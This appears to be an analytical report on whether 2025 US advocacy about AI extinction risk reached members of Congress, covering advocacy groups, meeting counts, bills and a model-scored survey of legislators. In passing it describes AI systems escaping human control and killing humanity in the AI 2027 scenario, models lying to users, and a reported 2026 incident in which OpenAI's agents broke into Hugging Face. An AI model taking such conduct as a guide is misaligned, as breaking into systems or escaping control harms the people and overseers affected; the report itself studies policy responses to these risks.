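# Whether 2025 extinction-risk advocacy reached US legislators despite federal deregulation

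## What extinction-risk advocates wanted in 2025 and where federal policy stood

In 2025 a loose movement of researchers, non-profit groups and public figures campaigned in the United States on the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Their campaigning and lobbying, called extinction-risk advocacy in this report, ran against the direction of federal policy. The second Trump administration took office in January 2025 and began removing rules on AI, while its allies in Congress tried to stop the states from enforcing theirs. Votes alone do not show whether the advocates persuaded legislators, because a senator can accept their argument and lose the vote, or vote their way for reasons unrelated to extinction.

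Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence, which some bills call artificial superintelligence or ASI, means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same matter. It became contested in 2025 because Congress had passed no general statute on frontier models, and legislatures in California, New York and elsewhere were writing their own.

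### The extinction argument and the main objection to it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues summarise the argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights with any certainty how the system would act in situations unlike its training. So nobody can install a chosen goal, or confirm that training has produced it. A system far more capable than people, pursuing some other goal, would have reason to stop people from interfering. It could then cause human extinction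 deliberately, for instance to keep people from building a rival system, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival. People could not recover from such a failure, so they could not learn from it as they usually do from accidents.

The main objection is that this reasoning concerns machines nobody had built. As evidence, Scher and colleagues point out that existing models sometimes lie to users and that users can trick them into breaking their rules. Critics can accept both points and still argue that these may be ordinary engineering faults. They do not establish that training produces a lasting goal, let alone one that a system would pursue against human resistance, and engineers can study each generation of models before the next arrives. Scher and colleagues concede that they do not fully defend their view of how hard the problem is, and offer what they call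 general intuitions.

Advocates argue that even if extinction is uncertain, no other industry would accept even a 10% chance of killing everyone. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. The survey is decent evidence that the worry was respectable among specialists, but it does little to establish the probability, since nobody has a track record of forecasting such events.

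### The public campaign

The campaign had roots in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, gathered signatures from scientists and company heads for its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement did not call for any particular law. The material that reached Washington in 2025 was more vivid, and by the autumn it made stronger demands.

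*AI 2027*, a story that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, narrates the near future in short dated chapters. Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In the story, a company called OpenBrain trains a model that is good at AI research and sets it to work on the next model. By early 2026, AI help makes research 50% faster. A later model triples the pace, and over the course of 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at everything. In one ending, called "race", the AI systems escape human control and kill humanity, while in the other, called "slowdown", people pull back before that happens.

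*AI 2027* is expressly a forecast and not a recommendation, so readers who wanted a law had to devise one themselves. Its title also misled people about the date. In November 2025 its authors added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI at publication, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. A legislator who cited 2027 as the expected date was therefore claiming more than they did. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, explained the difference on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the timeline had roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that the median had moved later by the time the scenario came out.

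In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is the thesis, with a condition that Scher and colleagues quote: the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques" and understand AI about as well as people do now. Yudkowsky and Soares think a safe superintelligence is possible in principle, but that nobody knows how to make one. Theirs is the strongest claim in the campaign, much stronger than a 10% risk, and it leaves very little room for a policy of careful building.

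The event with the widest reach came on 22 October, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter titled *Statement on Superintelligence*. The letter calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

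Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories on the day of release. The total later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, and the Future of Life Institute eventually listed 134,015. The kinds of people who signed mattered more to Congress than the number. The institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two broadcasters with large followings on the right. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. The signatories included evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on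 AI, five Nobel laureates, actors, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

The coalition's breadth makes it hard to tell how many signatories were worried about extinction. The paragraph above the demand lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, lost dignity and national security risks before "potential human extinction", and a person could have signed because of any of these. In the institute's accompanying poll, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing state of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", which appears to count everyone outside the 5%. The 64% is the better figure, because people can dislike the absence of rules without opposing superintelligence.

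### A ban, a pause and mandatory testing

Advocates asked for different policies, and people at the time confused them. A ban forbids building a certain kind of system, with no end date. A pause stops work for a period or until some condition is met. Mandatory testing lets companies keep building but requires them to submit their systems for examination, usually before release.

The October statement reads as a ban with conditions for ending it, but its signatories disagreed about whether it was a ban. One wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that the Future of Life Institute sought in a 2023 open letter. Russell said in the launch release, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence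 For Now*, interpreted it as ruling out any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He thought it was useful for establishing that many people held this view, whether or not a specific policy followed.

How much a ban on superintelligence would stop depends on where the limit is set. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation, counted in operations, above which a rule applies to a model. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the treaty would forbid new training runs at a scale that companies had already passed. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last decades, and they accept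 that it would give up the American technological lead. They also think that a US pause without China would buy only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so they want a treaty led by both governments. Members of Congress who saw AI chiefly as a contest with China had an obvious reason to resist such a treaty.

Mandatory testing is a much smaller demand than a ban, and it appeals to people who have never worried about extinction. A senator might want the government to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, or to find out what a foreign competitor's system can do. Support for testing is therefore weaker evidence that the extinction argument persuaded a legislator than support for a ban would be, unless the sponsor gives loss of control as the reason. The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would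 mandate testing.

### The administration's position to July 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the closest thing to a federal rule on frontier models. Among other things, it required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it in a general order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The legal database Counsel Stack notes that this order was separate from his better-known order on AI.

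Three days later, Trump issued the better-known order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The order did not replace the reporting requirement.

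Vice President JD Vance set the tone for federal policy on 11 February at an international AI summit in Paris, where he said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that he would like to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's discussions (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025). R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for favouring "permissionless innovation" over the precautionary principle, which requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they proceed. The October signatories would ask for nearly the opposite of permissionless innovation. Vance added that he did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking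 AI Agenda*, 2025).

Much of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July, is consistent with the speech. The plan describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy", at either the state or federal level. It directs agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, review Federal Trade Commission investigations opened under Biden, and consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funding. But it also says states should stay free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold innovation back too much.

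Other passages of the plan don't fit the label "deregulation" well. Its recommendations, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), include a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme to research interpretability (working out why a model produces what it does), AI control and resistance to attack. The plan justifies this research with a reason MIRI could also have given, that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", which makes their behaviour hard to predict. The plan also calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, to work with developers to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. An enforced rule would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

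In *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, lawyers at Steptoe asked whether the plan pursued AI safety under another name. They noted that the plan never uses the phrase "AI safety" and that the administration had renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI after the Paris speech. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours safeguards, credited parts of the plan with increasing oversight.

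Both readings are fair within limits, but the recommendations overlap only narrowly with the advocates' case. Officials wanted to understand and control AI systems so that the armed forces could rely on them. The recommendations do not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction, and they do not require developers to submit models for testing or to hold any back. Federal policy included no support for a ban or a pause. By the summer of 2025 the government was willing to build the means to test frontier models, but not to compel anyone to use them. In December Trump moved directly against state rules with an order published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

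### How a bill moves, and five levels of uptake

Executive orders bind federal agencies, but lasting requirements for AI companies generally have to come from Congress, which enacts very few proposals.

Any member may introduce a bill, alone or with cosponsors. The bill then goes to the committee that covers its subject. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party (in 2025, the Republicans in both chambers), decides whether the bill gets a hearing, at which witnesses testify, and a markup, at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills get neither, and the chair does not have to explain why. If the committee sends a bill on, the majority's leaders decide whether it gets time on the floor. In the Senate it usually also needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so the 53 Republican senators could not pass an ordinary bill alone. Both chambers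 must agree on the same text before it goes to the president. Members introduce well over 10,000 bills in each two-year Congress, and a few hundred become law. The rest lapse when the Congress ends, which is in January 2027 for bills introduced in 2025.

Members of Congress often try to get around a hostile committee chair by attaching a measure to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Another route is budget reconciliation, a Senate procedure that lets budget measures pass by simple majority but limits what they may contain. In 2025, supporters of a moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws, initially set at ten years, chose reconciliation.

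It follows that a bill's death in committee says little about what members think of its subject, and that its introduction says only a little more. Uptake, a legislator's adoption of the argument, is better treated as a scale, on which each level costs the member more than the one before:

1. Being briefed. The member or an aide sits through a meeting. This commits nobody to anything.
2. Speaking of it, in a hearing, an interview or an article, where voters and opponents can hear.
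3. Sponsoring a bill on it. Staff have to turn the worry into legal text, and the member's name stays on the result.
4. Voting for it. This is the first level at which members who would rather have no opinion must take a side, and few AI measures get that far.
5. Making it law, which takes both chambers and, short of a two-thirds override in each, the president.

The levels measure commitment to the argument, so a speech about chatbots and teenagers does not count as the second level, however alarmed the speaker is. The levels also do not rise and fall together. In late June 2025, the newsletter Transformer reported with some astonishment in *Washington is waking up to AGI* that lawmakers had discussed superintelligence in a House hearing. In the same issue, it said that Congress seemed poised to pursue the moratorium.

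The main events of the year, in order:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI |
| 23 January | Trump orders a policy of "global AI dominance" and an action plan |
| 11 February | Vance speaks in Paris |
| 3 April | Kokotajlo and colleagues publish *AI 2027* |
| 22 May | The House passes a budget bill that contains the moratorium |
| Late June | Members discuss AGI and superintelligence at a House hearing on China |
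| 1 July | The Senate votes 99–1 to strip the moratorium from the budget bill |
| 23 July | The White House releases the AI Action Plan |
| September | Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book; Hawley and Blumenthal introduce their testing bill |
| 22 October | The Future of Life Institute releases the Statement on Superintelligence |
| December | Trump signs an order against state AI laws |

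## Records of contact between advocates and Congress

Members of Congress do not have to publish whom they meet, so the main record of who briefed them on extinction risk in 2025 comes from the advocacy groups that did the briefing. These groups publish totals of their meetings, often while asking donors for money. The totals are evidence only of briefing, the lowest level of uptake. They need careful dating because several that look like figures for 2025 also cover much of 2024 or 2026.

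### The Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group started in June 2023, wanted Congress to pass binding safety law for the most advanced AI. In a spring 2025 fundraising appeal, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported 406 congressional meetings in under two years, with an average staff of about six.

Most of the Center's 406 meetings must have taken place before 2025. At an even pace, it held about 18 a month, so perhaps 70 to 90 fell between January 2025 and the appeal. The number may be somewhat higher, because the Center reached its full staff of ten only that January. Many of the meetings were repeat visits, since Green-Lowe says his staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers about once a quarter, for half an hour each time. Over seven or eight quarters, 406 meetings comes to between 50 and 60 a quarter. If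 his description is right, only about a hundred people handled AI policy in a Congress with 535 members' offices, plus committees. That is believable, because the Center estimated that an average staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a single meeting could take up all of that time.

The Center for AI Policy held happy hours and panels to find staffers it did not already know. The panels were about AI and music, education or national security, and the larger risks also came up. On 24 February 2025, according to its press release, the Center ran a technology exhibition in the Rayburn House Office Building. Fourteen university teams gave staffers interactive demonstrations of AI risks. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour. He is the only member of Congress Green-Lowe mentions as attending.

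Green-Lowe found it "humbling and startling" how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. An advocate has some reason to exaggerate this, because it makes his work look more necessary, but PauseAI US and ControlAI, two groups with a more radical request, described their meetings in much the same way. Two years after the Statement on AI Risk, then, many of the staff who advise members on AI had still not heard the argument, and advocates who met them in 2025 could tell them something new.

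The Center asked legislators to support its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024 and revised a year later to appeal to Republicans, with more private auditing and less bureaucracy. Developers of frontier models would have to submit them to private auditors. A small government office would check each audit and could block the model's release if it found the audit inadequate. Large data centres would have to know who their customers were, and wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. The government could also step in immediately if an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

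The bill does not include a ban or a pause. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than audits would, if anyone could enact and enforce it. He had stopped asking for one because his staff got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting" when they raised it. When they talked about mandatory audits, they were invited back, sometimes by more senior staff. The Center's meetings are therefore weaker evidence about the extinction argument than their number suggests, since its staff had already limited the request to what offices would listen to. The Center's list of dangers also included biological weapons, a danger that does not depend on loss of control.

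Green-Lowe also reported results beyond meetings. Three offices accepted his group's edits to draft bills, though he would not name the offices and none of the bills passed. Some offices invited proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, and the Center sent fifteen. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom the Center had endorsed, wrote to AI company heads about their voluntary security commitments in language similar to its candidate questionnaire. These results are better evidence than a meeting count, because an office has to do some work to change its own text. But none of them shows that a legislator accepted that AI could end humanity, and the documents Congress wrote for itself in those years are evidence against it. Green-Lowe describes two long, non-binding congressional reports on AI in which the words "existential" and "alignment" (the problem of making an AI system's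 goals match human ones) appear only in two footnotes, both dismissing existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence. He says some members and many staff had pushed unsuccessfully for a fuller treatment.

The appeal gave donors 30 days, but the money did not come and the Center closed. It had made mistakes. People familiar with its funding thought it had hired too quickly, and two founding team members left early. Its staff also blamed donors who preferred research to lobbying. The closure ended nearly two years of relationships on Capitol Hill and a plan to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in the autumn of 2025.

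### ControlAI's American count

ControlAI, a non-profit that had begun briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024, started work in the United States in mid-2025. It asks for a global prohibition on superintelligence and declines to campaign on other AI risks. ControlAI says on the page about its American work that it does not support moratoriums on data centres, because they do not deal with extinction. Its briefings therefore cover the extinction argument, while meetings with most other groups may not.

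In April 2026, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour wrote in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that ControlAI, with about one staff member, had personally briefed 18 members of Congress and over 90 congressional offices "in the past 5 months". On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author give the same numbers, but over about nine months and with 1.2 full-time staff. Andrea (2026), ControlAI's chief executive, had already reported the 90 offices in March.

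| When the figure appeared | What ControlAI had done in the US | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Briefed over 90 offices | Up to March 2026 | Andrea |
| April 2026 | Briefed 18 members and over 90 offices | "Past 5 months" | Miotti and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Briefed 18 members, and staff at over 90 offices | About 9 months | lgonza |
| By June 2026 | Briefed over 100 members and staff | Since mid-2025 | ControlAI |

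The number of members briefed in 2025 depends on whether the briefings took five months or nine. If they took five, they began around November, and at an even pace about seven of the 18 members heard the argument before the new year. If they took nine, they began around August, and the number is about ten. Both figures may be partly right if the briefings started slowly in the summer and most took place later. In either case, many of the 18 members heard the argument in 2026.

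Congress has 535 voting members, so all 18 members make up 3.4% of it, and the seven to ten probably reached in 2025 make up between 1.3% and 1.9%. The 90 offices represent about 17% of Congress if each belongs to a different member. This is impressive for one person working without an insider's contacts, but the argument had still reached very few elected members by the end of 2025, even if other groups briefed several times as many.

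Miotti and colleagues disagree with Green-Lowe about how lawmakers respond in meetings. They say that no one has ever explained the danger to lawmakers in plain terms, and that "a single honest conversation" is often enough to persuade one. Green-Lowe found that asking for a ban ended the conversation. Both were raising money for the approach they recommended. The dates may explain part of the disagreement, since his meetings ended in spring 2025 and ControlAI's American ones started later, after *AI 2027* and mostly after the Yudkowsky and Soares book. But ControlAI's confidence comes mainly from its work in Britain. For the US, it reports how many people it has briefed but has no equivalent of the signatures it collects in Britain.

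ControlAI also gives people tools for writing to their representatives. In a review covering December 2024 to January 2026, Andrea counts more than 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers from over 30,000 people, or about five messages each. By June 2026 the total was over 195,000. lgonza puts the British share at a little over 10,000, so most of the messages probably went to American offices. The British emails persuaded only an estimated five to ten parliamentarians to sign ControlAI's statement. Congressional offices receive a great deal of organised mail, and members learn little from many near-identical messages except that a campaign exists.

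### The British comparison

In Britain, ControlAI asks each lawmaker it briefs to sign a statement, which shows how many meetings led to public support. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez says that she and her colleagues wrote to parliamentarians without an introduction and kept following up. She began meetings by handing over the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and letting the parliamentarian read the list of signatories, because a lobbyist has no standing to assert that AI might cause extinction. She then explained why scientists and company heads might be worried. By mid-May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed.

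The rate later rose. Andrea reports that about half of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefs go on to support the campaign, and lgonza gives 48.5%, excluding people who signed without a meeting or before one started. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed the statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. If half of the 18 American members supported the campaign, it would have nine supporters in Congress, or 1.7% of the members.

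There are good reasons not to apply the British result to Congress. The British statement is milder than it sounds, because a parliamentarian can sign it without predicting extinction or favouring a ban. Signatories affirm that Nobel laureates and company heads have called extinction risk a priority and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. Members of Congress are instead asked to support a global prohibition, which the US government has not promised. Nearly half of the British signatories are unelected members of the House of Lords. Everyone in the sample had also agreed to a meeting about AI risk, which the least sympathetic parliamentarians presumably had not.

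lgonza's evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI gained 125 in 16 months with roughly three people on the work. It is an outside evaluation only in a loose sense. lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped found and that collaborates with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on the draft. They disclose all this. The choice of comparison is also kind to ControlAI, because speed of signing is what its method is built to maximise. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, one of the eight, took three and a half years and ended with the Climate Change Act.

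By spring 2026, British support had begun to lead to parliamentary action. The House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March, a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, though the Commons had not considered it by early May. The briefings therefore led to some action, but much less than the number of signatories might suggest. In April 2026, ControlAI had about 110 British signatories but counted only 21 public declarations by British lawmakers it had briefed that explicitly mentioned AI extinction or preventing superintelligence.

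### The other groups and their requests

PauseAI US, a grassroots group, raises extinction as directly as ControlAI does. It asks congressional offices to support a global treaty halting the development of frontier AI, and offers the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill as a more moderate option. In late 2024, after a few months in Washington, its organiser had spoken to 16 offices and hoped to reach more than 50 others within six months. He found them more receptive to talk of losing control of AI than one might expect, and occasionally even to a pause. His account is more positive than Green-Lowe's, but it is only an organiser's impression.

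PauseAI US's largest effort was its first national lobbying conference, held in Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026. It included a workshop followed by meetings at House and Senate offices and a demonstration outside the Capitol. At least sixty volunteers had appointments. One small group, which included an employee of MIRI, expected to meet Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas in person. A vote kept her from the meeting, so her staff took it and she stopped by only to say hello. An advocacy group could defensibly count that as a meeting with a member, an office or a staffer.

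MIRI asks for the international halt in its draft treaty and does not present the danger as something more familiar. The Future of Life Institute is harder to classify, because its president, Tegmark, argues from extinction while the institute brings together people with other complaints, as it did for its October 2025 statement. At its "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September 2026, which drew nearly 300 people, Senator Bernie Sanders warned about AI escaping human control. Steve Bannon spoke directly after him, called for expelling Chinese nationals from American laboratories, and told the audience, "We're not doomers" (KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026)). A legislator who hears from that coalition may become worried about AI without hearing much about extinction.

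The AI Policy Network works closer to the national-security establishment. Its representative, Mark Beall, testified at the June 2025 House hearing on China. Transformer reported that a member there credited his testimony with showing that superintelligence was an existential threat. Americans for Responsible Innovation relies least on the extinction argument. It argues for safeguards in general, including consumer protection, and it opposed the moratorium. Green-Lowe says the group had built its brand around moderate measures, such as funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards. He thought such bills were reasonably likely to pass once Congress focused on AI.

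### Lobbying money

Organisations that spend more than a fairly small amount on lobbying the federal government must file quarterly reports. Each report shows the organisation's estimated spending, the issues and bills it lobbied on, and whether it contacted the House, the Senate or an agency. The reports omit the names of the members the organisation met, what it told them, and most advertising and public campaigning.

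Meta spent $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to Green-Lowe, and only part of that went to AI. If the share was a tenth, it would be $2.4 million, six times the maximum of $400,000 that the Center for AI Policy sought on Manifund, a donation platform, when it was about to close. The comparison is rough, since one figure is for a year's lobbying and the other is for an emergency appeal. Miotti and colleagues think ControlAI would need about $50 million a year to have a real chance of getting an international ban, which they put at roughly 10%. That budget would cover all of ControlAI's work in every country, including about 18 people to brief Congress full-time, and is about twice what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2024.

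British records are more informative about access because ministers there publish their meetings. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry or its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. This is partly because ControlAI mostly seeks meetings with ordinary members of Parliament, but it means the ministers who would have to write a law were hearing almost entirely from industry and its allies.

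American companies also brief Congress on AI risk, so it is harder to attribute a member's concern to advocates. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic met a House committee to discuss models with advanced hacking abilities (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026)). *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Punchbowl News report that OpenAI contacted a number of congressional offices on 9 September and urged members to act, as part of a campaign for mandatory national safety requirements. A member who favoured such requirements that month could have got the idea from an advocate, from OpenAI or from the news.

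### From a meeting to persuasion

Green-Lowe, who had good reason to play up his access, concedes that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with a junior congressional aide, because humouring them is easier than refusing. As better evidence, he points to repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers, and to offices that contacted him for advice. García Martínez writes that parliamentarians will not tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time, so she looks for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event. Most of the American record is thin by that standard, because it consists of totals, with few of the people involved named.

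Of all members of Congress, Sanders has the clearest public record of contact with advocates, but contact alone does not show that they discussed extinction. On 18 November 2025 he appeared at Georgetown University with Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. The Georgetown Voice's student report *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025) describes a conversation about mass unemployment, chatbots as companions, armies of robots, and billionaires who would keep the gains. Sanders framed the struggle as one over who controls AI and who benefits from it.

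Five months later, Sanders hosted a discussion at the Capitol focused on existential risk, with Tegmark, the Montreal researcher David Krueger, and two Chinese experts by video link. He cited the 2023 statement and said that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026)). He was arguing for urgency, so he may have been unfair to his colleagues, but he was in a position to know. He made the remark on 29 April 2026, after the Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings and ControlAI's visits to 90 offices.

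### Hinton's closed briefing, September 2026

On 16 September 2026, Sanders brought Hinton and other specialists to the Capitol to brief senators and representatives in private. They were the most senior audience on record for the extinction-risk argument. Curi (2026) had announced the briefing in the Axios article *Scoop* as a bipartisan session on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed the speakers beforehand as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

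Sanders invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican was Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to NBC News, as cited in SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026). Nobody took a transcript or testified under oath, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026), so accounts of the session depend on what participants told reporters as they left. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that Hinton told lawmakers during the briefing that they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, but SBS and HuffPost Greece report that he said this to reporters afterwards.

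The briefing is poor evidence about 2025 because members attended it two months after the Hugging Face break-in, which Hinton called a "little Chernobyl", and while AI companies were calling for a slowdown. It does show that advocates made their argument to elected members in person, and that at least one member repeated it in the advocates' terms. Kennedy said afterwards that if there were even a 1% chance of AI becoming an independent species superior to people and endangering them, Congress should take it seriously. He added that he did not think Congress was ready to attempt a global solution.

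## Members of Congress who voiced concern in public

A public statement is better evidence of persuasion than a meeting, because the member chooses to make it and anyone can check the wording. *What Washington Says About AGI*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 16 January 2026, is the most systematic attempt to collect such statements. It used language models to research every sitting member of Congress, at a cost of a few hundred dollars.

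### A survey scored by language models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how "AGI-pilled" they were (slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously), how much they worried about existential risk, and how far their views on AI depended on competition with China. For existential risk, GPT-4o had instructions to look for fear of harm to humanity, not only to the United States. On the China scale, 0 meant that China played no part in the member's views, and 100 meant that it was the only motive.

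*What Washington Says About AGI* lists 21 members of Congress who take AGI seriously. Its search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 other members, or 28% of Congress.

| Main concern, according to the survey | Members |
|---|---|
| Safety | Blumenthal (D), Foster (D), Hawley (R), Krishnamoorthi (D), Lieu (D), Moran (R), Sanders (I), Sherman (D), Tokuda (D), Wasserman Schultz (D) |
| Safety, but only partly or uncertainly | Beyer (D), Crenshaw (R), Murphy (D), Rounds (R) |
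| Losing the race with China | Burlison (R), Crawford (R), Guthrie (R), Mace (R), Ricketts (R), Slotkin (D), Westerman (R) |

The 21 members listed are ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent, so awareness of AGI does not follow party lines. Seven of them mainly fear losing to China. One of the seven, Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina, said that if the US fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison." These seven accept the advocates' premise that AGI may be coming and conclude that the US should build it first. The other 14, about 2.6% of Congress, show some concern about safety, and only four of them are Republicans.

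Even the count of 14 may be too high. The author says that Jill Tokuda's place on the list rests on very few statements, that Nathaniel Moran is still very focused on China, and that Mike Rounds talks about dual-use risks, which come from civilian technology that people can turn into weapons.

The scores are noisy. GPT-4o assigns a probability to each possible score, and the author averages them. If it gives 90 and 30 equal probability, the member gets 60, which matches neither reading. The author thinks there is much more signal than noise, but also says that rescoring the same quotes with more specific instructions might give much more useful results. Noise is a bigger problem for a short list drawn from a large group. If the scoring wrongly promoted 2% of the roughly 380 members who had quotes, seven or eight of the 21 names would be mistakes. The author checked the quotes in the post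 and some of the scores, but wrongly omitted members are harder to catch than wrongly included ones, because finding them would require rereading the files on hundreds of people.

The 151 members with blank entries are unlikely to change the list much. If they talked about AGI as often as the other members, the list would gain about eight names. The real number is probably lower, since a search would usually have found something if a member had spoken about AGI.

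Most of the members with the highest existential-risk scores were Democrats, but the party pattern deserves little weight because the author conceded that the graph "looks mostly like noise." The author also suspected that moderates worried less than members at either extreme. A commenter replied that Congress has few moderates, so both ends of the graph would look crowded anyway.

The scores also don't depend on when a statement was made, so a speech from 2005 counts as much as one from December 2025. This is a bigger limitation for judging the 2025 advocacy.

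### Who was already worried before 2025

Only members who first clearly said in 2025 that AI might escape human control can count as new uptake, because the 2025 campaign cannot have caused statements that a member was already making in 2023. The resulting count is a maximum, since some of these members may have made earlier statements that were not found.

| Member | Earliest relevant statement | Subject | New in 2025? |
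|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Sherman | 2005 | Loss of control | No |
| Ted Lieu | 2023 | Extinction | No |
| Richard Blumenthal | 2023 | Loss of control | No |
| Don Beyer | 2024 | Extinction | No |
| Bill Foster | Undated | Growth of AI capabilities | Unclear |
| Bernie Sanders | Summer 2025 | Loss of control, alongside jobs | Yes |
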